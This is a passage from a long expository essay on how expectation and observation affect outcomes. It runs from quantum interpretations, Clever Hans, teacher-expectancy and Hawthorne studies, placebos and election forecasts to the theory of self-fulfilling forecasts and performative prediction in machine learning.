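| Spontaneous collapse | The superposition breaks down by itself | None, because nobody could reverse a real observer's measurement | 4 percent |
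| QBism | Someone has a new experience | Single results that hold for everyone | A handful of write-in answers |

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and others called theirs merely adequate or useful. *Nature* had e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers, and those who answered may not be typical.

### What the experiments exclude

Unless superdeterminism is true, the Bell tests rule out any account in which each result is a single fact for everyone and depends only on the local equipment and the properties the particles already had. The tests do not show which part of that account is wrong. Bohmians allow nonlocal causes, while many-worlds theorists and QBists deny that each result is a single fact for everyone. So far both choices fit the results equally well. The local friendliness experiments would narrow the choice only if the systems playing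 the "friends" were observers, and nobody has reversed a measurement made by anything most people would call an observer.

Experiments may settle some of this. Laboratory tests could support or refute collapse theories, and in 2025 physicists argued that the speed at which particles tunnel through barriers does not fit Bohm's theory. In the *Nature* survey, 58 percent of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the accounts.

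But even the accounts most favourable to Wheeler do not imply that every fact depends on observers. They concern the results of particular measurements, such as whether a given photon passes a filter. Every electron has the same electric charge whichever experiment a physicist chooses. One eighth of the light gets through the three filters even if the person who sets them up expects none to, as most people do the first time they see it.

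## How strongly expectation and observation change people

Animals and people can notice what an investigator expects and respond to it, whereas a physicist's confidence that a photon will pass a filter has no effect on the photon. Psychologists and doctors have measured responses to expectation for more than a century, and most of the effects that hold up are smaller than those in the famous stories.

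### A horse and sixty rats

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked Hans to add three and four, he tapped his hoof seven times. He also answered strangers, even when von Osten was out of sight, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely.

In an investigation published in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared how the horse Hans did when the questioner knew the answer and when he didn't. To test the second case, for example, two people would each whisper a number to Hans, so that neither knew the sum. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when he didn't. Hans also did badly when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

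Pfungst found that people who asked the horse Hans a question then bent forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and raised their heads a tiny amount when the taps reached the number they expected. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. When Pfungst played the horse, tapping while visitors thought of numbers, nearly all of them gave him the same signals without realising it. Hans could not add, so a questioner who thought that three and four make eight would presumably have got eight taps and written down an answer that his own expectation had produced.

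Experimenters may do something similar to their own subjects. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. In fact all the rats came from the same ordinary stock, and the researchers had assigned them at random. Each rat ran a simple maze ten times a day for five days. The rats described as good at mazes averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day, and the others about 1.5.

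The students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more gently, which could have made the animals calmer and quicker to learn. If so, the students' expectations changed the rats. But the students also scored the runs, so some of the difference may have come from generous scoring. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because nobody unaware of the labels scored the same runs.

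Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of such effects in 1978. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) reports that only about a third of them showed an effect, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between expectation and outcome. Chance alone would produce far fewer positive results, but an experimenter who tries to produce the effect will still often fail.

### The pupils who were going to bloom

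In 1968 Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, published the best-known experiment on expectations. They gave an ordinary IQ test to the children at an elementary school, but called it the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They then chose a fifth of the pupils at random and told the teachers that the test had identified them. Eight months later, these pupils had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the others, and 7 points more on the reasoning part of the test. Their teachers also rated them as happier and more curious.

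Critics questioned whether anyone's intelligence had changed. The overall result depended on large gains in the first and second grades, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that small children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they feel like trying. The teachers also gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the pupils who were on the list.

Some of the scores were hard to believe. The test's norms covered only scores from 60 to 160, yet one child had supposedly gone from 17 to 110. Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* reports a reanalysis which found that a handful of such scores produced most of the effect. Utne Reader's *Great Expectations* adds that some teachers hardly looked at the list of names, which makes it hard to see how the list could have changed their behaviour. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*,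 Jussim finds it almost impossible to say what conclusions the study justifies. He thinks its effects were weak and fleeting even if the results are taken at face value.

Rosenthal tried again at another school and found no gain. Other researchers ran their own versions with mixed results, until Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments. On average, the pupils whom researchers had praised to their teachers scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on most IQ tests it is 15 points, so the gain was less than 2 points.) But the result varied with how long the teachers had known the pupils before they heard the false information:

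| Weeks the teacher had known the pupils | Experiments | Average advantage, in standard deviations | In IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | about 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | about 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | about 1 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | slightly below 0 |

The likely reason is that teachers who already knew their pupils didn't believe the researchers. In one experiment that started after months of lessons, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve. These experiments therefore mainly show that it is hard to give teachers false expectations about pupils they already know. They provide little evidence of what effect such expectations would have if teachers held them.

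The pattern by age fits this explanation fairly well. When teachers had known their classes for two weeks or less, the effect was about 0.3 in the first two grades, close to zero in grades three to six, and about 0.25 in grade seven. The reappearance in grade seven is surprising because older children are supposed to be harder to influence. Raudenbush suggests that by third grade a child has a reputation in the school, so her next teacher has heard about her before meeting her. In grade seven she moves to a new school, where the teachers know little about her.

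He also checked whether biased testing produced the gains. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the effect was 0.34 when the testers knew which children the researchers had named and 0.21 when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But in one of the experiments, which assigned both kinds of tester at random, the effect was 0.85 with testers who knew and 0.19 with testers who didn't. Coaching or lenient scoring can therefore inflate the result a great deal, though some effect seems to remain without them.

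Real teachers form expectations from homework, earlier marks and conversation, and these are mostly accurate. To estimate whether they also influence results, researchers test whether pupils whose teachers thought especially well of them did better by the end of the year than their earlier results predicted. In a book chapter also titled *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim lists every numerical study of this kind he knows of. Most found an effect between 0.10 and 0.20, with an average between 0.07 and 0.17. This means that when a teacher's expectations of a pupil are one standard deviation higher, the pupil's results are roughly a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Even these estimates may be too high, because a good teacher notices things about a pupil that earlier marks leave out.

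Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, conclude from 35 years of research that the effects of teachers' expectations do not accumulate much and may be more likely to fade. If they did accumulate, even a small effect could matter, since a pupil who gained 0.15 standard deviations every year for six years would finish 0.9 standard deviations ahead. Jussim and Harber think powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. They leave open whether expectations change intelligence, the claim that made the 1968 study famous.

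### Being watched

People who know they are being studied may change their behavior even if the researcher expects nothing in particular. This is usually called the *Hawthorne effect*, after Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the textbook story, output rose with every change, even when the room got dimmer, because the workers liked the attention.

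For decades nobody properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data cover three rooms of women who assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so the women first worked under the new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply from Saturday to Monday after these changes, but it rose just as much when the lights stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low.

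The effect also looks weaker in the longer record than in the usual descriptions of the data, which Levitt and List call "entirely fictional". In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to about 10 percent above its starting level, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the second round, the engineers changed the lights in only one room, yet output rose in the other two as well. Output fell in all three rooms the next summer, which suggests that the women produced less in summer.

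They did find hints of a subtler effect. After they allowed for the weather, the amount of light and the general upward trend, output was 3 to 4 percent higher during experiments. This difference disappeared when they compared days in the same room and the same month, so output did not jump when an experiment began or drop when it ended. The difference could still reflect an effect that built up over several months, or an unrelated improvement in the room where the experiments continued. The women's output also responded more to lamps, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, though even a fairly large change in the lamps raised it by less than 1 percent.

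Studies designed to detect the effect provide better evidence. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 of these, nearly all in health research. Some compared people who had filled in a questionnaire about their habits with people who had not. Others compared doctors or nurses who knew they were being observed with those who did not. Twelve of the 19 studies found at least some statistically significant effect.

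When researchers measured whether people did something, such as taking a test or washing their hands, being studied multiplied the odds that they did it by about 1.17 overall. If half the people would have done it anyway, that raises the share to about 54 percent. In the randomised trials alone, the figure was 1.06, which would raise the share from 50 percent to between 51 and 52 percent and could be due to chance. The observational studies gave larger estimates but are more open to bias.

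McCambridge and colleagues doubt that these results reflect a single effect. The studies had not tested the usual explanation, that people try to do what they think the researcher wants, and other explanations are possible. For example, a researcher's question about a cancer test may lead a patient to consider having one for the first time. She would then be responding to information rather than to what she thinks the researcher wants. People also differ in how they react to being watched. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a meta-analysis of filmed studies, estimates that about 15 percent of people changed their behaviour.

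### Placebos and no treatment

If a doctor gives her patients sugar pills and they recover, she cannot conclude that the pills or the patients' faith in them helped, because many would have recovered anyway. To measure the pills' effect, she needs to compare these patients with a group that gets nothing.

*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined 37 trials that randomly assigned 2,900 patients to no treatment, a placebo or a real treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations on average, those on a placebo by 0.44 and those on a real treatment by 1.01. The placebo added only about 0.20, so more than half the improvement among patients who took one would have happened without it.

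Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche had already compared placebos with no treatment across medicine. According to *Placebo in Surgical Research*, they found that patients on a placebo reported feeling better, but that there was no significant benefit on objective measures such as blood pressure, or in trials that recorded only whether each patient had improved. In their first review, from 2001, placebos reduced pain by about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The main analysis in their later Cochrane review covers 202 trials, according to *Placebo response and effect in randomized clinical trials*. They again found effects on pain and nausea, but thought these were hard to distinguish from biased reporting.

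Biased reporting is a serious problem here because patients who get no treatment know they aren't being treated. A man who has taken a pill may say his back hurts less because he wants to be polite or thinks it should hurt less, but he may also really be in less pain. Nobody can check his answer, because there is no better measure of his pain than what he reports.

An asthma trial by Michael Wechsler and colleagues, published in 2011, shows how far patients' reports can differ from measurements. Patients received a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, fake acupuncture or no treatment on different visits. They reported about 50 percent improvement with the real inhaler, nearly as much with either placebo, and about 21 percent with no treatment. But the amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by about 20 percent with the real inhaler and only about 7 percent in each of the other three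 conditions. A patient judging by how he felt might have thought a fake inhaler was controlling his asthma.

There is some evidence, however, that expecting to get better can affect the body itself as well as symptoms, perhaps through the nervous system. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* re-examined 26 of Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche's trials in which researchers had measured something in the body. In the 20 trials with physical measures, such as blood pressure, patients on a placebo did 0.22 standard deviations better than untreated patients. In the six with biochemical measures, such as substances in the blood, they did 0.17 worse, but six trials are too few to show that placebos worsen blood chemistry.

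### Songs and elections

A placebo works on one patient's expectations, whereas a popularity ranking can affect thousands of people, each of whom adds to it. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), the study with the reversed song rankings described earlier, recruited 12,207 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands.

The false ranking became true over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. Visitors who saw the false download counts also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because the counts steered them towards songs they didn't like.

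*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could work. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but some ignore the ranking and choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option a little more popular, which encourages a few more people to choose it, and so on until it becomes the most popular. This works only if people can judge the options for themselves. Anyone can listen to a song before downloading it, but the depositors in Merton's bank story could not inspect the bank's accounts before joining the queue.

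Election forecasts might also affect the behaviour they predict. A candidate whom polls put at 55 percent of the vote may have an 87 percent chance of winning, which sounds much more decisive. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans the vote share, the probability of winning or both. Those who saw only the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote, while those who saw only the probability expected 64.6 percent. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

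About 93 percent said they would vote, whichever figures they saw. Saying so cost them nothing, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams for five rounds. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote, which they thought would improve their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that the researchers had in fact chosen at random.

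Players voted less often as the forecast moved away from even odds. Compared with a 50 percent chance of winning for one team, a 70 percent chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points and a 90 percent chance lowered it by 6.9. Changing the predicted share of the vote had no detectable effect. A $1 vote was worth buying only if it had more than a one in four chance of deciding the round, so the players were not simply maximising their winnings. They seem to have judged more loosely whether their vote might matter.

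Westwood and colleagues note that forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, and that she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one point each. But players in the game were about equally likely to stay home whether their team was ahead or behind. If real voters did the same, the forecasts would have reduced turnout without much changing who won. The researchers argue that Democrats saw more of the forecasts, but that does not show how many of them stayed home as a result. They accept in a post reprinted on R-bloggers that their work cannot show whether forecasts decided the election.

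In real elections, the effect on turnout varies. When American television networks announced a winner before polls had closed in the West, turnout there fell slightly in most studies. In French overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out, turnout was 12 percentage points lower. Phone calls telling people that a race was close raised turnout, but postcards did not, though many people may never have read them. The French result may be a poor guide to the effect of ordinary forecasts, because an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the winner than a forecast that gives a candidate a 70 percent chance.

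A mistake in 2018 suggests how much attention people paid to forecasts. On the night the Democrats won the House of Representatives, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping it, because its program had misread partial counts. Republicans' odds on a betting site rose above 50 percent, and the interest rate on US government bonds rose slightly. The forecast was wrong, so its accuracy cannot explain why the markets followed it, though some traders may have misread the same early counts.

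### Separating influence from accuracy

When researchers choose at random which pupils to praise, which rats to call bright or which odds to display, they rule out the possibility that the expectation was simply accurate. But random choice doesn't show whether the expectation changed the person or only how the results were recorded. To find that out, someone who doesn't know who is in which group has to measure the results, which is called *blinding*.

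In a blinded drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the new drug. The patients who get it and those who don't should therefore expect about the same benefit, so a difference between the two groups is due to the drug. But this comparison can't show how much expectation contributed, since it helped both groups equally. Measuring that also requires an untreated group, whose members inevitably know they are untreated.

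When researchers take these precautions, the effects usually shrink to a few percentage points or a fifth of a standard deviation. They tend to be largest when people have little other information, as with a teacher in the first week of term, and to fade as people gather their own evidence. This pattern is less certain than the individual results because it comes mostly from comparing different experiments. Small effects can still do harm, since a 3-point change in turnout can decide a close election if it comes mainly from one side.

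Comparison with a control group can also fail to reveal the effect of being studied. In a French trial with 10,597 patients, some doctors' waiting rooms displayed posters and leaflets about flu vaccination and others did not. The posters made no difference. But according to *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, vaccination rose by about 3 percent in both groups compared with the year before, while it fell by 2.4 percent across the district. Perhaps knowing they were in a trial led the doctors to encourage more patients to get vaccinated. Practices that join trials may also differ from those that don't. The researchers could notice the rise only because the health authorities kept figures for people outside the trial.

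## Whether a prediction that changes its target can be right

An economist who knows that growers react to his forecasts can try to allow for it. If he expects the announcement of a glut to make them plant less, he can forecast a smaller harvest instead. But they will react to that figure too, so he has to revise it again. Two papers published in 1954 argued that he can still find a forecast that will be correct after growers react to it.

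### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani looked for a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. Suppose the wheat harvest must be between 0 and 100 million tonnes, and an economist knows what harvest would follow any forecast he might publish. A forecast of 0 would be too low or exactly right, because the harvest can't be smaller, and a forecast of 100 would be too high or exactly right. If the harvest changes gradually as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, it can't go from being larger than the forecast to being smaller without equalling it at some point. The economist should publish the forecast at which the two are equal.

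Harel separates the three assumptions the argument needs. The outcome must have a lower and an upper limit, every possible forecast must lead to a definite outcome, and the outcome must respond continuously to the forecast, without jumps. Forecasting several quantities at once, such as the prices of wheat, barley and oats, requires a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the conclusion is the same.

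Herbert Simon applied the proof to elections in the same year. In an invented example, suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses half a point for every point the forecast is above 50. If a pollster publishes 60, she gets 55. If he publishes 55, she gets 57.5. If he publishes 56.7, she gets 56.7. That is the only accurate forecast he can publish, and it differs from the 60 he would predict if he kept his forecast private.

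### Four ways people might respond

The theorem guarantees that at least one correct forecast exists, but there may be several, and a forecaster may not find one by correcting her mistakes. Four invented cases show what can happen. In each, *p* is the published probability of an event, and a forecast is correct if it equals the chance of the event after people hear the forecast. A single season is not enough to check this, but if the same situation came up many times, an event with a correct forecast of 0.6 would happen about 60 percent of the time.

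| Case | Chance of the event once *p* is published | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm growers | 0.8 − 0.5*p* | 0.533 |
| Nervous growers | 1.2 − 1.5*p*, within the limits of 0 and 1 | 0.48 |
| Road closure | 1 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| Bank run | 0.9 if *p* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The calm growers plant somewhat less wheat when they hear that a glut is likely. With no warning, the chance of a glut is 0.8. If the economist publishes 0.8, the chance falls to 0.4. If he publishes 0.4 the next year, it rises to 0.6. If he keeps publishing the latest figure, the chance becomes 0.5, then 0.55. Each forecast is half as far from 0.533 as the one before, and on the opposite side, so the forecasts converge on 0.533. He can reach it without understanding the growers, as long as they react the same way every year.

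The nervous growers react three times as strongly. The correct forecast is 0.48, and if the economist published it, he would have no reason to change it. But if he starts close to it, at 0.5, the chance becomes 0.45. He publishes that, and his next figures are 0.525, 0.41, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.71. His forecasts soon swing between 0 and 1. He could still find 0.48 by moving only halfway towards the latest result each time, which would take him from 0.5 to 0.475 and then to 0.481. The swings therefore depend partly on how the growers react and partly on how much he corrects.

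In the road closure example, an accident is certain during a storm unless the council closes a mountain road, which it does whenever the published chance of an accident is at least 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.4, the council leaves the road open and there is an accident, but if the forecaster publishes 0.6, the council closes it and there is none. Whatever number the forecaster publishes, a different one would have been more accurate. Someone who knew the council's rule and saw the published forecast could still privately predict each accident perfectly.

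In the bank run, customers stay calm if the published chance of a run is below 0.5 and mostly panic if it is higher. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 finds that the chance was 0.1, publishes that and is right from then on. One who starts at 0.6 ends up publishing 0.9, which is also right. The two final forecasts have the same expected squared error, a common measure of accuracy, so any reason to prefer 0.1 must be something other than accuracy, such as the customers' interest in keeping their savings.

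Harel says that self-fulfilling reactions can only help a forecaster. That is true if the forecaster wants to be proved right, since either number she publishes will almost certainly be correct. But a customer who asks whether the bank will survive wants to learn something about the bank, and the forecaster cannot answer him until she has decided what to publish.

### When the theorem does not apply

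Harel accepts the proof but disputes its assumptions. He thinks continuity fails in many ordinary cases, including elections. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can be 40 or 50 percent but never 42, so it cannot change smoothly. Newspapers also round their forecasts, and readers treat 42.8752 percent as 43. Similarly, shops charge $39.99 because they believe noticeably fewer people will buy at $40, and if they are right, demand drops suddenly at that point.

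Some of these jumps matter less than others. If each voter changes her mind at a different forecast, the result moves by one vote at a time, and the pollster can still find a forecast that is right to within one vote. That error is trivial in an electorate of ten million, though large in a group of ten. Rounding could do more harm, because a change from 49 to 50 percent in the headlines might sway thousands of voters at once. The bank run also has a jump but still has two correct forecasts, so continuity guarantees a fixed point but isn't always necessary for one. Harel concludes only that where continuity fails, one has to check the particular case to see whether a correct public forecast exists.

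His next objection concerns reactions that nobody can foresee, like the engineer's invention in his asteroid example. Grunberg and Modigliani had an answer. They were asking what difference publication makes, so they assumed that the forecaster could already predict correctly in private. They argued that this requires knowing how people form expectations and act on them, and that with this knowledge she can also work out their reaction to a public forecast.

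But a forecaster may predict well in private without knowing either. Her method might work only until she publishes a forecast, just as the models that Lucas criticised could fail once policy changed. Harel grants that invention is a problem for private predictions too, since people also invent things when nobody has predicted anything, but he argues that an alarming prediction makes invention more likely. Even then, there may be a forecast that would come true, but nobody could calculate it beforehand.

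Hostile reactions are worse, because the people reacting want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to matching coins with an opponent who sees your coin before he chooses his own. They agreed that a correct public prediction is then impossible, but thought the case had little practical importance. Harel disagrees. He imagines a ministry economist who sets the price of wheat after predicting how much growers will supply at that price. The growers want a higher price, so they grow less than he predicted. They lose money this year, but the shortage makes his price look too low, and the minister may raise it. Shortages often follow real price controls, and Harel suggests that firms sometimes hold back supply in this way. He admits that this would be hard to prove, because the firms would hide it, and economists have other explanations for the shortages.

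The sociologist Richard Henshel went further and suggested that the theorem might be logically perfect yet apply to nothing. That seems too strong. In the voting game run by Westwood and colleagues, turnout fell steadily as the forecast moved away from even odds. The theorem applies to a reaction like that, though not to an opponent who controls the result and moves last.

### Models that change their own data

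Machine learning researchers met a form of the same problem. A company trains a model on past data and starts using it, and the model's accuracy falls because people now behave differently. The usual response is to retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when the retraining can stop. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges him a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises his chance of default.

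A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The authors' main device is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the pattern of data that would appear once people had reacted to the model with parameters θ. In the bank's case, the data *z* would be the applicants' finances and whether they repaid. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

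The *loss*, ℓ(*z*; θ), measures how badly the model does on one piece of data. Its average over the data that the model itself produces is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ)

A model can then be the best in two ways. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself produce. For a single published probability scored by squared error, a stable forecast is exactly a fixed point. A stable lending model may still make mistakes, because even the best formula of its type may fit the applicants badly.

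Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable model if the reaction is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity*, or how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by treating each pattern of data as a heap of earth and asking how much work it would take to turn one heap into the other, counting both the amount moved and the distance.
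- β (beta) is the *smoothness* of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. A small β means gentle changes.
- γ (gamma) is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means a narrow valley, whose bottom moves little when the data push on it.

Retraining settles if

ε < γ / β

and each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

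With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. For the calm growers, ε is 0.5, so each of the economist's errors was half the size of the one before. For the nervous growers, ε is 1.5, so the errors grew by half each time until they reached the limits. In the road closure and the bank run, a tiny change in the forecast can transform the outcome, so no finite ε describes them.

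The condition is sufficient, but a model that fails it may still settle, as the bank run did. The paper shows that if any one of the three requirements is dropped, retraining never settles in some cases. One case uses a loss that is a straight line, so γ is 0. The lowest point of a sloping line is always at one end. Even a very slight reaction can tilt the line the other way, and the model then jumps from one end of its range to the other each time the company retrains it.

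### Why a wrong forecast can score best

Stable and optimal forecasts can differ even for the calm growers. If the economist publishes *p*, his expected squared error is

(0.8 − 0.5*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.2 + 0.5*p*)*p*² = 0.8 − 2.1*p* + 2*p*²

The first term covers years with a glut and the second covers years without one. Their sum is lowest at *p* = 0.525. But if he publishes 0.525, the chance of a glut becomes 0.5375, so the forecast with the best expected score is wrong.

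This happens because expected squared error has two parts. One is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The other is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest at a chance of 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. By announcing a figure that is slightly too low, the economist makes a glut slightly more likely, which moves its chance further from 0.5 and makes it easier to predict. The reduction in uncertainty is slightly larger than the error he adds, so his expected squared error falls, though here only from 0.24889 to 0.24875.

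Self-fulfilling forecasts can produce a larger gap. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to a bank. Suppose risky applicants would have a 0.7 chance of defaulting if the bank forecast 0.5, and each 0.1 added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.02 because the bank charges them more. The stable forecast is 0.75, at which 75 percent default. But the forecast with the lowest expected error is 0.83, at which about 77 percent default. The bank would get a better score by overstating the risk, and more of its customers would be unable to repay.

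No forecast is stable in the road closure example, but 0.5 is optimal because any other forecast would be further from the result it brought about. When the forecaster says 0.5, the council closes the road and no accident happens, so the forecast is off by 0.5 every time.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if the loss is strongly convex and the reaction limited, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. This bound can be much larger than the actual distance. For the calm growers, it allows a gap of 0.5, half the range of possible forecasts, though the actual gap is less than 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal. They found conditions under which the performative risk has a single valley, so that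 a company can look for the optimal model by moving steadily downhill.

A stable model is usually much easier to find than an optimal one. A company can check that a model is stable using only the data that appear after it starts using the model, but to check that the model is optimal, it has to know what would have happened with every other model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, say that users of models usually want the optimum and often settle for stability. Whether they should want the optimum depends on what the loss measures. In the example, a bank that minimised its forecasting errors would do so by harming its borrowers.

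### Schools, jumps and random choices

Some American schools use a model to predict which pupils will graduate, and give extra help to those whose predicted chance falls below a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin that pupils' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Harel worried about this sort of discontinuity.

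A prediction that changes its target can leave a school with no correct forecast. Suppose the school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.7, and a girl has a 0.6 chance without help and a 0.9 chance with it. If the model predicts 0.6, she gets help and her chance becomes 0.9. If it predicts 0.9, she gets no help and her chance is 0.6. The school can avoid the contradiction by asking for her chance with help and her chance without it. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a similar remedy for a bank, which could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. They add that this would not stop applicants from changing their finances to get a better prediction, which is harder to fix.

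Learning both figures is also difficult. If the school has always helped every pupil with a forecast of 0.6, it has never seen how such pupils do without help, so it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the help from the effect of whatever made the model predict 0.6. The surest way to find out is to vary the treatment among similar pupils, as in the classroom experiments on teachers' expectations, but a school may be unwilling to withhold help at random.

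Farina and Perdomo instead get around the missing fixed point by choosing at random among several models. In the road closure example, suppose the forecaster publishes the average of all past results, counting an accident as 1 and a safe storm as 0. After two storms, one with an accident and one without, she publishes 0.5. The council closes the road, so the average falls to 0.33. Her next forecasts are 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they approach 0.5. Accidents happen in half the storms. In hindsight, no single forecast, repeated every time, would have fitted those results noticeably better. If she picks at random from the forecasts she has used, the mixture is close to stable.

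Their theorem generalizes this to any learning method with *no regret*, meaning its average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The mixture of models that such a method produces becomes stable however people react, even if their reactions jump at a cutoff or are far stronger than ε < γ/β allows. Ordinary methods such as retraining on all past data have no regret for suitable losses.

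The result is impressive because finding a single stable model can be extremely hard even when one exists. Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the task is *PPAD-hard* once the reaction is too strong for the condition above. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. A forecaster who publishes one number can close in on the crossing point by trial and error, but a model with thousands of parameters has too many combinations for that.

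A stable mixture is useful because it gives the forecaster no reason to retrain, but it is not a correct forecast in the sense Grunberg and Modigliani wanted. On the mountain road, an accident never follows a forecast of 0.5 and always follows a lower one. The forecasts look reasonable only on average, so they help the driver very little. A driver who noticed the pattern could do much better by ignoring the number and checking whether the road was open.

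### What the theory leaves out

Reactions also take time. Traffic may adjust to a new navigation app within hours, while people who want a loan may need years to learn what improves their score under a bank's model. If the model is retrained before people finish reacting, it learns from a temporary mixture of old and new behaviour. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Brown and others in which the data depend on the previous data as well as on the latest model. Retraining can still settle on a stable model in this case, under somewhat stricter conditions.

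Strong reactions add to the delay. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that retraining slows down as the strength of the feedback approaches the limit of 1. Cutting an error to less than a tenth of its original size takes four rounds at a strength of 0.5 and 45 rounds at 0.95. If the bank had to wait a year in each round for borrowers to react, the proof that its model would eventually settle would be of little use.

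Several forecasters may also make predictions at the same time. If two navigation apps both send drivers down the same side road to avoid an accident, each app's journey-time estimate depends on what the other recommends. Some studies find conditions under which every company's model settles as it is retrained, and others find that the models can keep changing chaotically. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to this case.

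The largest gap in this research is real-world evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map from real life by putting a series of models into use and recording how people responded to each. Such a study would be slow, expensive and perhaps unethical. Most experiments instead take real records, such as a set of loan applications, and add a formula for how applicants would react. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, each applicant changed some financial details by an amount that depended on ε. Such a test can show that retraining settles when ε is small, but not how large ε is for actual borrowers. That value matters because *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which extends the theory to language models, still gives a small sensitivity as the standard condition for convergence.

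Researchers also disagree about whether to correct for people's reactions at all. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review 84 works on the subject and illustrate the problem with two hospital models. The first predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can visit them at home. If the visits work, the patients stay well and the predictions turn out false. The second predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

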